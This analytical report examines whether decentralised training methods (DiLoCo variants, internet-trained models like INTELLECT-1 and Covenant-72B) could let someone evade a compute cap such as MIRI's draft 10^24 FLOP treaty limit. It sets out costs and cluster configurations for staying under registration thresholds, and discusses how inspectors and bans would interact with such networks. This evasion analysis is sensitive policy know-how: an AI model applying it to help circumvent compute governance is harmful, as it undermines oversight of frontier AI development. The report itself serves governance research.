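DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo both make every replica wait for the slowest. Google researchers removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026). Each replica trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors.

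The syncer updates one fragment of the model at a time. It waits for a minimum number of replicas, which can be just one, and then gives others a short grace period if there is time to spare. It averages the fragments it has received, giving more weight to replicas that have processed more data, and sends the result back. If a replica crashes, the syncer leaves it out, and the replica catches up when it returns.

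The researchers tested the design with eight replicas, dividing the model into 24 fragments and synchronising each one every 24 steps. They simulated the failures of a data centre with 1.2 million chips, each breaking down about once a year, so that at least one failed every minute on average. While training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens under these conditions, the cluster did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could continue without failed chips. The design's average scores were 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for ordinary training.

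The method also matched ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In another test, half the replicas ran on a different generation of chip. The average image score was 37.6 when the syncer waited for all eight replicas, but 25.7 when it went ahead as soon as one was ready. With the grace period, the score was 37.0 and no chips were idle.

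Google used data-centre networks and a few thousand real chips, so these results don't show that the method works over home internet. They do suggest that a distributed run would be harder to stop, because if inspectors closed one of eight sites, the other seven could keep training as long as the syncer kept running.

### How much quality is lost

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary training. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas, which synchronised every 30 steps, and searched for the best settings for each. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1 percent higher for the largest. With two replicas, the largest model's loss was slightly lower than in ordinary training.

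They then used their results to predict good settings for larger models. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas again did slightly better than ordinary training, and four did 0.3 percent worse. The gap for four replicas was slightly smaller at 4 billion parameters, so it may not keep shrinking as models grow. They didn't test eight replicas on these larger models.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In ordinary training, Charles and colleagues found that loss was proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of N, and loss was proportional to compute^−0.048. On that curve, making up for a 1 percent higher loss takes about 23 percent more compute. Making up for the higher loss with eight replicas would therefore take about 2.2 times as much compute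 for the smallest model and 1.3 times as much for the 2.4-billion-parameter one.

Epoch interprets the same study as showing that training on eight nodes takes 1.5 times as much compute as training an equally good model on one. Epoch also gives a "naive" estimate that 10,000 nodes would take six times as much compute as one, which follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute by 1.5. This is a large extrapolation, because the study's data stop at eight nodes.

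### What larger numbers of replicas do

In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) tested up to 96 replicas. With AdamW, a 512-million-parameter model had a 12 percent higher loss than the same model trained in the ordinary way. On the curve from Charles and colleagues, that is equivalent to more than a tenfold reduction in compute, while Epoch's rule gives a factor of about 2.4 for 96 nodes. The conversion is rough because the two studies used different data and chose batch sizes differently, but it suggests that Epoch's estimate could be far too low for standard DiLoCo.

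The penalty depended heavily on the optimiser. The loss rose by 7.7 percent with Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW. It rose by 4.4 percent with SOAP and only 2.1 percent with SPlus. Both SOAP and SPlus take account of how changes to different parameters are related.

Belilovsky and colleagues found that drift between synchronisations was not the main cause, because 64 of their 178-million-parameter replicas still did much worse than one cluster when they synchronised after every step. The total batch size is fixed, so adding replicas gives each one less data per step and makes its gradient noisier. AdamW rescales each gradient using an estimate of the gradients' usual size. Rescaling 64 noisy gradients and then averaging them gives a different result from averaging first and rescaling once. SPlus and SOAP keep the noise from building up in a few directions, so more of it cancels in the average.

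The percentages compare each optimiser with its own performance on a single cluster, where SPlus does worse than SOAP. The SPlus model trained on 96 replicas had a loss of 2.663. On one cluster, SOAP reached 2.563 and AdamW 2.646. An evader using 96 nodes and SPlus, the newer optimiser, could therefore almost match a single cluster using AdamW, the standard one. But the evader's loss would be nearly 4 percent higher than SOAP's on a single cluster, a gap equivalent to a little over twice the compute.

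Changing the outer step may also help. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a method that evens out the averaged update so that a few directions don't dominate it. In tests with 8 to 128 replicas, the method's advantage over DiLoCo was largest with many replicas.

The table compares the main results. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so the figures from Koneputugodage and colleagues can be converted to the same scale.

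| Study | Parameters | Replicas | Extra loss compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1% |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 0.3% |
| Koneputugodage and colleagues, DiLoCo, every 100 steps | 1.5 billion | 8 | 2.2% after 10 billion tokens, 1.6% after 30 billion |
| Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, LACCO | 500 million | 4 | 0.1% |
| Belilovsky and colleagues, AdamW | 512 million | 96 | 12% |
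| Belilovsky and colleagues, SPlus | 512 million | 96 | 2.1% |

The number of nodes therefore matters a lot. Seven clusters of 16 H100s, the smallest group that could reach the MIRI limit in nine months, are within the range researchers have tested, and the penalty for that many is modest. A network of 10,000 small contributors is far outside that range. The penalty for using many replicas also seems to shrink as models grow. Belilovsky and colleagues measured a penalty of 11 percent at 178 million parameters and about 9 percent at 512 million, using 64 replicas and AdamW. Nobody knows whether that trend continues to the roughly 100 billion parameters that would suit a run of 10^24 FLOP.

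### How long replicas can work alone

The fifteen-month figure assumes that replicas can go 500 steps between synchronisations. Researchers disagree about whether this works for large models. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer gaps did less harm to larger models. Koneputugodage and colleagues found the opposite. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 hardly affected a model of 160 million parameters but clearly hurt models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 17.53 with ordinary training, 18.65 with DiLoCo at 100 steps, 22.67 at 500 and 28.17 at 1,000.

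Those runs were short, so they may exaggerate the harm. Processing 10 billion tokens took about 19,000 steps, so replicas that synchronised every 500 steps did so only 38 times. A run as long as DeepSeek-V3's would synchronise about 470 times at the same interval. But if a large model had to synchronise every 100 steps, the fifteen months would become more than six years, and the developer would have to compress the updates much further.

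### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In pre-training, every node produces gradients, which are as large as the model. Epoch explains that reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses more chip time to generate the model's attempts at a task than to learn from their scores, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

Nodes can generate attempts without communicating with each other. A node that only generates text needs a recent copy of the model, but it has no gradient to share and doesn't need to store optimiser state. It sends back text, and a 10,000-token attempt takes up tens of kilobytes, while one update for a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

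The nodes still have to download new weights as the model learns. At 60 megabits a second, downloading 64 gigabytes takes almost two and a half hours. Asynchronous reinforcement learning makes this delay manageable by letting nodes keep generating attempts with a slightly outdated model, often two to five updates old, while the new one downloads. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, this way. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model. The system also discarded groups of attempts that had all scored the same, because the model couldn't learn from them, and this shifted even more of the work to the generating nodes.

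Some chips must still calculate gradients and update the weights, and these need fast links or one of the DiLoCo methods, but they can be a small part of the total. Reinforcement learning also starts from a trained model, so an evader could skip the stage that is hardest to distribute by downloading a model with open weights. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by setting a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. One unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would reach that cap in about six months at 40 percent utilisation. Reinforcement learning would take longer because generating text uses chips less efficiently.

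## What has been trained over the internet, and how much computing power could be pooled

Most experiments on slow connections used small models, and some only simulated the network. A few start-ups have tried the methods over the real internet, using chips in different countries and contributors they don't employ. Their largest finished run used a little under half the MIRI compute limit.

### The public training runs

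Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens in 42 days between October and November 2024. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that grew from four nodes to 14, in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. Thirty sponsors lent the machines. The chips spent 96 percent of their time computing when all the nodes were in the United States, and 83 percent when the nodes were spread across three continents.

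Each INTELLECT-1 node had eight H100s, half the registration threshold in the MIRI draft. At its largest, the network had 112 H100s, as many as the seven small clusters that could together reach the MIRI limit. The run gives some idea of how much efficiency such clusters would lose by working apart. Its chips reached 43 percent of their peak speed when they didn't have to communicate and 36 percent when they communicated across the world. At those rates, 112 H100s would take about 240 or 290 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the slow connections would delay an evader by about seven weeks. The network was fragile, and the team had to restart from a saved copy of the model when four of 12 nodes dropped out at once.

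Nous Research, another start-up, then trained Consilience 40B, which has 40 billion parameters. The company's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls it the largest distributed pre-training run up to that time. The run used about 1.2 trillion tokens and about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Having shown that the network worked, Nous turned to smaller experiments to improve its data so that it could train better models.

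Covenant AI finished the largest run so far. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience had accepted only approved contributors, but anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join this run. At least 70 contributors did, and an average of about 17 contributed updates to the model in each round. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

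Strangers might cheat, for example by copying someone else's update to collect a reward. Covenant AI therefore ran a validator, a program that tested samples of the updates to see whether they reduced the model's errors. The validator also checked whether an update helped more on the data assigned to its contributor than on other data. Contributors who passed earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

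Pluralis has concentrated on smaller chips. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, each holding only part of the model. In 2026 it ran Pluralis-8B in a similar way. A dashboard that Pluralis published during the run shows that the whole network had the peak speed of about 29 H100s. Pluralis supplied 92 percent of that, and outside contributors supplied the rest, equivalent to two or three H100s. The chips reached 20.5 percent of their peak speed, about half of what a central cluster achieves, so the network did slightly less useful work than one unregistered cluster of 16 H100s. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026, but that run was a test of the system and used only 62.4 billion tokens and about 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

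0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary connections of 1 gigabit a second, using technology it developed with China Mobile. The model has 48 percent more parameters than Covenant-72B, but compute also depends on the number of training tokens. 0G Labs began retraining the model publicly in March 2026 and promised to release the weights. As of late 2026, no completed internet run was known to have used more compute than Covenant-72B.

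### Post-training over the internet

Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, starting from the model QwQ-32B. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that anyone could contribute chips to generate attempts at maths and coding problems, while a trusted central cluster updated the weights. Sending each new version of the weights to the contributors took 14 minutes on average. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in the run.

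INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test, but it got slightly worse at following instructions. Kryś and colleagues point to later tests in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they couldn't tell whether decentralised training was the cause. Jaghouar and colleagues think large gains were hard to find because QwQ-32B had already been through so much reinforcement learning. The run is therefore good evidence that the system works, but only weak evidence that it can make a model much more capable. Prime Intellect used a central cluster for its next and larger run, INTELLECT-3.

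Nous Research made a more direct comparison by post-training its 36-billion-parameter model, Hermes 4.3, once in the ordinary way and once on 24 nodes in data centres connected over the internet. The internet run processed data about as quickly, and the resulting model scored better on a set of tests. But Nous also used a different optimiser for that run, so the connection wasn't the only difference, and the company was testing its own product.

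### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on the models from the three largest pre-training runs and on two centrally trained models of about Covenant-72B's size. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and guessing scores about 25%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a short description. The compute figures come from the 6ND formula.

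| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | Central | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
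| Llama 2 70B | Central | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on both tests, and it did no better than guessing on MMLU. Covenant-72B did far better than Consilience with less than twice its compute, so compute alone is a poor predictor of how good one of these models will be.

Covenant-72B looks competitive with the centrally trained models, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training data. Better data could hide any drop in performance caused by distributed training. Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in their data and training methods as well as their networks. A controlled test would be to train the same 72-billion-parameter model in a single data centre.

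Kryś and colleagues observe that internet-trained models do worse than centrally trained models of a similar size, but this can be misleading because central developers usually train on more data. In tests by Jaghouar and colleagues, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 on MMLU, a little above the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and well below the 13-billion-parameter one, both trained on a trillion tokens. Epoch compares models by compute and rates INTELLECT-1 about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that used a similar amount of compute at around the same time. On that comparison, distributed training reduced INTELLECT-1's capability very little.

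### Close to the limit, far from the frontier

Covenant AI could have reached the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP by running its network for another three months at the same pace. Each contributor processed about 11.8 million tokens in a round of just over 21 minutes. With 17 contributors, that is about 7 × 10^16 useful operations a second, and at that rate the whole run would take about 81 days without interruptions.

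Covenant AI's contributors would have had to register under the draft, though. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the minimum of eight B200s comes to about 18 H100-equivalents, just above the threshold of 16.

The largest centralized runs use far more compute. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* treats xAI's Grok 4 as the largest run up to 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Rahman quotes estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. No public estimate has turned up for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the current gap may be larger.

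A single donor can also provide more compute than all the contributors to an internet run combined. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a public run on chips given by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and well over the MIRI limit.

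### Whether decentralised training is catching up

Epoch finds that the largest decentralised runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up with frontier training in about five and a half years.

The most recent runs have grown more slowly than that trend. Covenant-72B came out 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, or growth of about five times a year. Growth of 20 times a year would have meant about 54 times as much compute, or more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and one large project could change the growth rate. But decentralised training was tiny in 2020, and rapid growth is much easier when a project needs dozens of chips instead of thousands.

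Epoch may also have overstated the biggest network's speed. In late 2025 it put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The finished run averaged about 7 × 10^16, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower. Epoch may have counted the chips' peak speed instead of the speed they achieved.

The world has enough chips for a decentralised run. Epoch estimated the total stock of AI hardware at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, with less than 2 percent of it in the largest single data centre. Many of the chips elsewhere probably sit idle part of the time. A network of 112 H100s would need about one in every 140,000 of the total. It is much harder to estimate how many owners would lend or rent their chips to such a run, so Sevilla looks at two earlier projects that pooled hardware from many people.

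### Folding@home: volunteers for a good cause

Folding@home is a volunteer computing project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, more than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined at the time. In 100 days, a network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 20 times the MIRI limit and roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

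Kryś and colleagues warn against converting this figure directly into AI training, because the project drew on about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors to do very different work. An AI training network with the same raw speed and Pluralis-8B's low efficiency would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. By Epoch's rough rule for 10,000 nodes, the resulting model would be about as good as one trained centrally with a sixth of the compute, or 7 × 10^23 FLOP. It would be much weaker than GPT-4, but the run would still be illegal because the limit is on operations, not model quality.

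The motives were different too. Folding@home reached its peak during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people could help medical research while giving up almost nothing. It could advertise openly, and its volunteers didn't risk prosecution. A banned AI project would have to ask people to break the law to help train a model that many might consider dangerous. Some would still join out of principle or curiosity, but we can't estimate how many from Folding@home's turnout.

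Volunteers have so far contributed little to AI training, even without a ban. INTELLECT-1's sponsors included companies with spare H100s, and Covenant AI paid its contributors. Pluralis attracted more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs to one run, but outsiders later supplied only a small part of the computing power for Pluralis-8B. Folding@home is better treated as a generous upper estimate of what unpaid volunteers could provide than as a forecast.

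### Bitcoin: investors who expect a profit

Bitcoin pays miners to run machines that secure its network. Sevilla values their hardware and buildings at about $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is six times the size of Grok 4's run and 3,000 times the MIRI limit.

This compares only money, because Bitcoin machines can do little except mine Bitcoin. To match Bitcoin, investors would have to spend another $30 billion on AI chips, and they would also need time. The Bitcoin network took 12 years to grow from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts, according to Jaghouar and colleagues, who use it to argue that decentralised AI could outgrow any central data centre.

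Paying people for computing power is likely to work less well for AI training than it does for Bitcoin. Anyone can check a Bitcoin miner's work almost instantly, and miners are paid in a currency they can sell. Checking a contribution to a model is harder, so Covenant AI and Prime Intellect had to build special systems for it. A training network must also find someone who will eventually pay for the model, and most businesses would be reluctant to buy an illegal one.

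Profit also encourages people to build large sites, since these are cheaper to run. Sevilla's own estimate uses the costs of IREN, a company that builds megawatt-scale mining facilities. An AI network that paid as well as Bitcoin would probably attract similar companies, and their sites would be far above any registration threshold. So Bitcoin shows that payment can attract a lot of hardware, but not that the hardware would be in small, hidden clusters.

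### What a ban would do to an open network

Sevilla assumes in his forecast that growth continues "unimpeded". A ban would interfere with how these projects find contributors, pay them and share the results.

An open network can't easily keep out inspectors, because anyone can join, including an official. Covenant AI's contributors could all see where the others stored their updates, and Lidin and colleagues could count the participants from the blockchain's permanent record. INTELLECT-2 depended on a central service that had every contributor's internet address. Prime Intellect also had a public dashboard for INTELLECT-1 and thanked its sponsors by name or username.

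Networks advertised as decentralised still depend on companies that a government can act against. Covenant AI's contributors exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, an American internet company, and Prime Intellect ran a central cluster. If most of the chips belong to one firm, as with Pluralis-8B, closing that firm ends the run. Nous uses a blockchain to coordinate runs without a human intermediary, so its network might be harder to stop.

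Governments could disrupt payments to contributors by ordering exchanges not to trade a network's currency. They wouldn't have to stop every trade, because contributors have less reason to buy expensive chips if they can't be sure of selling the currency they earn. Publishing the finished model would give investigators evidence of the crime, but keeping it secret would remove much of the appeal for contributors who want AI to be open to everyone.

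A ban would therefore make another Folding@home or Bitcoin unlikely, but it would do less to stop a small private group. Covenant-72B needed only about 17 contributors at a time, and a group of that size could recruit people it already knew. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the number of people who might join hardly matters. It matters much more under the 10^27 FLOP limits in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay, because only a network on the scale of Bitcoin could exceed them.

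### Companies that train across several sites

Large AI companies have shown that distance alone does not prevent training across multiple sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft is planning a network to train models across distant regions.

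Epoch estimated that a company could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days by connecting 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would have 10 gigawatts of power in total and be linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. They would synchronise after every batch, as in ordinary training, which would avoid the loss of quality that comes with DiLoCo. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and synchronising would add at most five days to the run. The cables would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

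A network like this would be useless for hiding a run. Each link would need about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The smallest site would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 chips, almost 7,000 times as many as the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft allows without registration. Rahman notes that inspectors can find such sites from satellite images and records of power use. An evader would have to use much smaller sites and slower connections, so INTELLECT-1 is a better guide to a secret run than anything Google or Microsoft has done.

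### A volunteer network, a company and a state

A company with many hidden sites would avoid most of the problems of an open network. It wouldn't need to advertise, pay strangers or publish the model, and because it would own all the nodes, it wouldn't have to check them for cheating. The size of its network would depend on how many chips it could buy and how many employees it could trust, so Folding@home and Bitcoin are weak evidence of how much computing power it could pool. It could leave the network running for a year or more, while a volunteer project has to keep people interested. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B show that the training itself would probably work at this scale. Neither project tried to hide its training, so they don't show that anyone could keep it secret.

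A government has less need to split up a run. It can put chips on a military base, order staff to keep quiet and refuse to let inspectors in. A single site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size below which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get much harder, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days at 40 percent utilisation. Distributed training would be useful to a government mainly if it wanted to match frontier training runs. One such site would take about four years to match the computation used to train Grok 4, while five, connected by the government's own cables, could do it in about ten months.

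## What a prohibited run would cost on clusters below the limit

The most direct estimate of how much hardware a developer would need for a secret network comes from Rahman's simulation, which MIRI published in May 2026. He extended the losses that researchers had measured in small distributed experiments to bigger models and more sites, then looked for the cheapest set of unregistered clusters that could reach each of several amounts of compute.

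### The conditions

Most of the conditions in Rahman's simulation make evasion harder. No cluster may exceed 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest registration threshold he found in any proposal. The clusters communicate over consumer internet connections, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre, and inspectors are looking for them. He simulates only pre-training, because it needs the most communication, and assumes that an evader who manages it will find fine-tuning relatively easy.

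He is more generous with time and allows up to 740 days. The figure comes from an argument by Epoch AI about when a long run stops being worthwhile. While one developer trains, chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets grow, so a rival who starts later can finish with a better model. The longest sensible run, in years, is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where g_H, g_S and g_I are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending (strictly, the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples). Hardware now improves 1.37-fold a year, software threefold, and spending grows 3.5-fold, which gives about four and a half months. Under the draft treaty, Rahman assumes growth of 6 percent, 50 percent and 3 percent, which gives 740 days. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and only the other two rates fell, the formula would give about ten months.

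### Three amounts of compute

A legal limit counts operations, but an evader also cares how good the model is, so Rahman keeps track of three quantities:

- Raw compute is the number of operations the chips perform for training.
- Local-equivalent compute is raw compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, η, which accounts for the losses from spreading the work out.
- Quality-adjusted compute is local-equivalent compute multiplied by a second factor, χ, which corrects for a model that is too small for the amount of data it trains on.

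The efficiency factor is itself a product: η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep.

η_H is the loss from synchronising rarely. Rahman models it as 1 − α log10(H), where H is the number of steps between synchronisations and α gets smaller as models grow. With 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so making the interval ten times longer costs five percentage points. η_comp is the loss from compressing updates. He sets it at 0.99 because Covenant-72B compressed its updates heavily with almost no harm.

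η_rep, the loss from averaging many replicas, usually matters most. Training is a bit like walking downhill in search of the lowest point. If two replicas go down parallel valleys, the average of their positions may be on the ridge between them. In the simulation this factor ranges from 0.90 to 0.15. When several clusters have to share one copy of the model, a fourth factor covers the loss from compressing the data that passes between them.

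The correction for size, χ, is needed because a small cluster can't hold a very large model. An evader with a lot of compute has to train a small model on more and more data, and the model improves less with each extra token. Rahman uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard formula for dividing compute between parameters and data, to calculate how much compute an equally good model would have needed if its size and training data had been well balanced.

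### The prices

The table gives the cheapest configuration for each target. Raw compute here is local-equivalent compute divided by η.

| Target (FLOP) | Clusters | Hardware cost | Raw compute | Local-equivalent compute | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft limit, 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 | $6.3 million | 5.7 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
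| EU threshold, 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 101 | $91 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| California threshold, 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

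Rahman puts the cost of evading the three legal thresholds at $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion. The figures for 10^25 and 10^26 operations are higher than necessary because he sizes the networks by local-equivalent compute, while a legal threshold counts every operation, including wasted ones. In 740 days, one small cluster working at 40 percent of its peak 8-bit speed performs about 8.1 × 10^23 operations. Thirteen clusters would cross 10^25 for about $12 million, and 124 would cross 10^26 for about $112 million.

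An evader who spends $112 million wants a good model, not just a run that exceeds a compute threshold. The quality-adjusted figures therefore matter more, both to the evader and to anyone worried about what the model can do. They rise much more slowly than the cost. The 34-cluster network provides 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP of quality-adjusted compute. The 4,706-cluster network costs 124 times as much but provides only 3.3 times as much quality-adjusted compute.

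Still, a law set at 10^24 FLOP would fail in practice. For $31 million, an evader could train a model that would take more than six times the legal limit to train on a single efficient cluster. Distributing a run of this size makes it about three times as expensive as training in one place. According to Rahman, the extra cost is not a great barrier, and using an average Chinese internet connection would raise the total only from $31 million to $34 million.

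### Two clusters for two years

The cheapest case is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose an evader has two clusters of 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic.

1. Each chip can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 32 chips have a peak speed of 6.3 × 10^16.
2. There are about 64 million seconds in 740 days. At full speed, the chips would perform 4.05 × 10^24 operations.
3. At an assumed 40 percent utilisation, they perform 1.6 × 10^24. This is the raw compute.
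4. With two replicas, η is 0.80, which leaves about 1.3 × 10^24 of local-equivalent compute.

The model is nearly the right size for its data (χ is 0.98), so the quality-adjusted figure is almost the same as the unadjusted one. Rahman's result is right, given his assumptions.

The result depends on the assumption of 8-bit arithmetic. At 16-bit speed, the same two clusters would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 740 days and stay within the limit. Using 8-bit arithmetic wouldn't require them to register. As MIRI explains, the draft also expresses its registration threshold as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each, so doubling the speed by halving the precision makes no difference. At 8-bit speed, the clusters would cross the legal limit even at 25 percent utilisation.

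The smallest case, with two clusters, needs most of the two years to reach the limit. In six months the clusters would perform about 4 × 10^23 raw operations, equivalent to 3.2 × 10^23 on a single cluster, or about a third of the limit. Rahman writes that even in six months his configurations exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". This is wrong for two clusters. It is also wrong for the larger networks if each has to reach the threshold it was meant to evade, because six months is only a quarter of 740 days. The 34 clusters, for example, would perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in six months, which is well above the MIRI limit but below the EU's threshold.

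An evader in a hurry could buy more hardware. Five clusters would perform about 10^24 operations in six months and cost about $4 million. So Rahman understates how much time matters, but his main conclusion about the MIRI limit still holds. His proposed memory limit wouldn't change that conclusion, because a cluster of 16 H100s has exactly as much memory as he would allow.

### Whether the result is a frontier model

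Rahman's figures don't support his conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". MIRI repeats the claim in its summary of the paper, calling the models "frontier-level".

The best model in the table is equivalent to one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of efficient, centralised compute, which is about the estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model. GPT-5 took about three times that much compute, and Grok 4 took about 24 times as much, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The network that matches GPT-5 in local-equivalent compute would produce a model equivalent to one trained efficiently with less than a third of GPT-5's compute, because the model would be too small for the amount of training data.

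Rahman thinks the quality adjustment is too harsh on models that train on somewhat more data than the Chinchilla law recommends. Developers often do this deliberately, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run afterwards. The objection is reasonable for the networks with two or seven clusters, where the model is trained on 30 or 40 percent more data than recommended. In the largest network, the model is trained on 51 times the recommended amount, which is more than any developer would choose in order to save on running costs.

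Better algorithms would let a developer who spent GPT-4's compute in 2026 train a much better model than GPT-4. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low estimate, it would fall by a factor of 27 over three years. DeepSeek-V3 came close to the state of the art in 2025 with only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $6.3 million in the simulation. An evader might well match a good model from the recent past. But the leading developers also have good algorithms, some of them secret, and far more compute.

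An evader's model would also have to compete with models that already exist. The draft treaty lets people keep running existing systems, including ones trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, so a new model trained illegally with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP might be weaker than one that anyone could use legally. The illegal model would lack the safeguards that companies put on their own models, but so would an open-weight model whose safeguards someone had removed.

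A small secret run is a weak threat at the start of a ban, but it becomes more serious if the evader's algorithms improve while legal AI development stands still. At the 50 percent yearly improvement that Rahman assumes under a treaty, the largest network in the table would take almost eight years to close the 24-fold gap with Grok 4 on the same hardware. If algorithms improved threefold a year, it would take about three.

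### How far the estimates go beyond the experiments

Rahman fitted his main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. He then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of replicas. The estimated cost of a run therefore becomes less certain as the run gets larger.

The estimate for a run of 10^24 FLOP requires little extrapolation. The evader would train a model of 91 billion parameters, only slightly larger than Covenant-72B, using two replicas and far fewer sites. Covenant-72B used a little under a third of the raw compute that the two clusters would perform. Rahman's 20 percent deduction for a run with two replicas also looks cautious, because Charles and colleagues found that two replicas did slightly better than ordinary training at 10 billion parameters.

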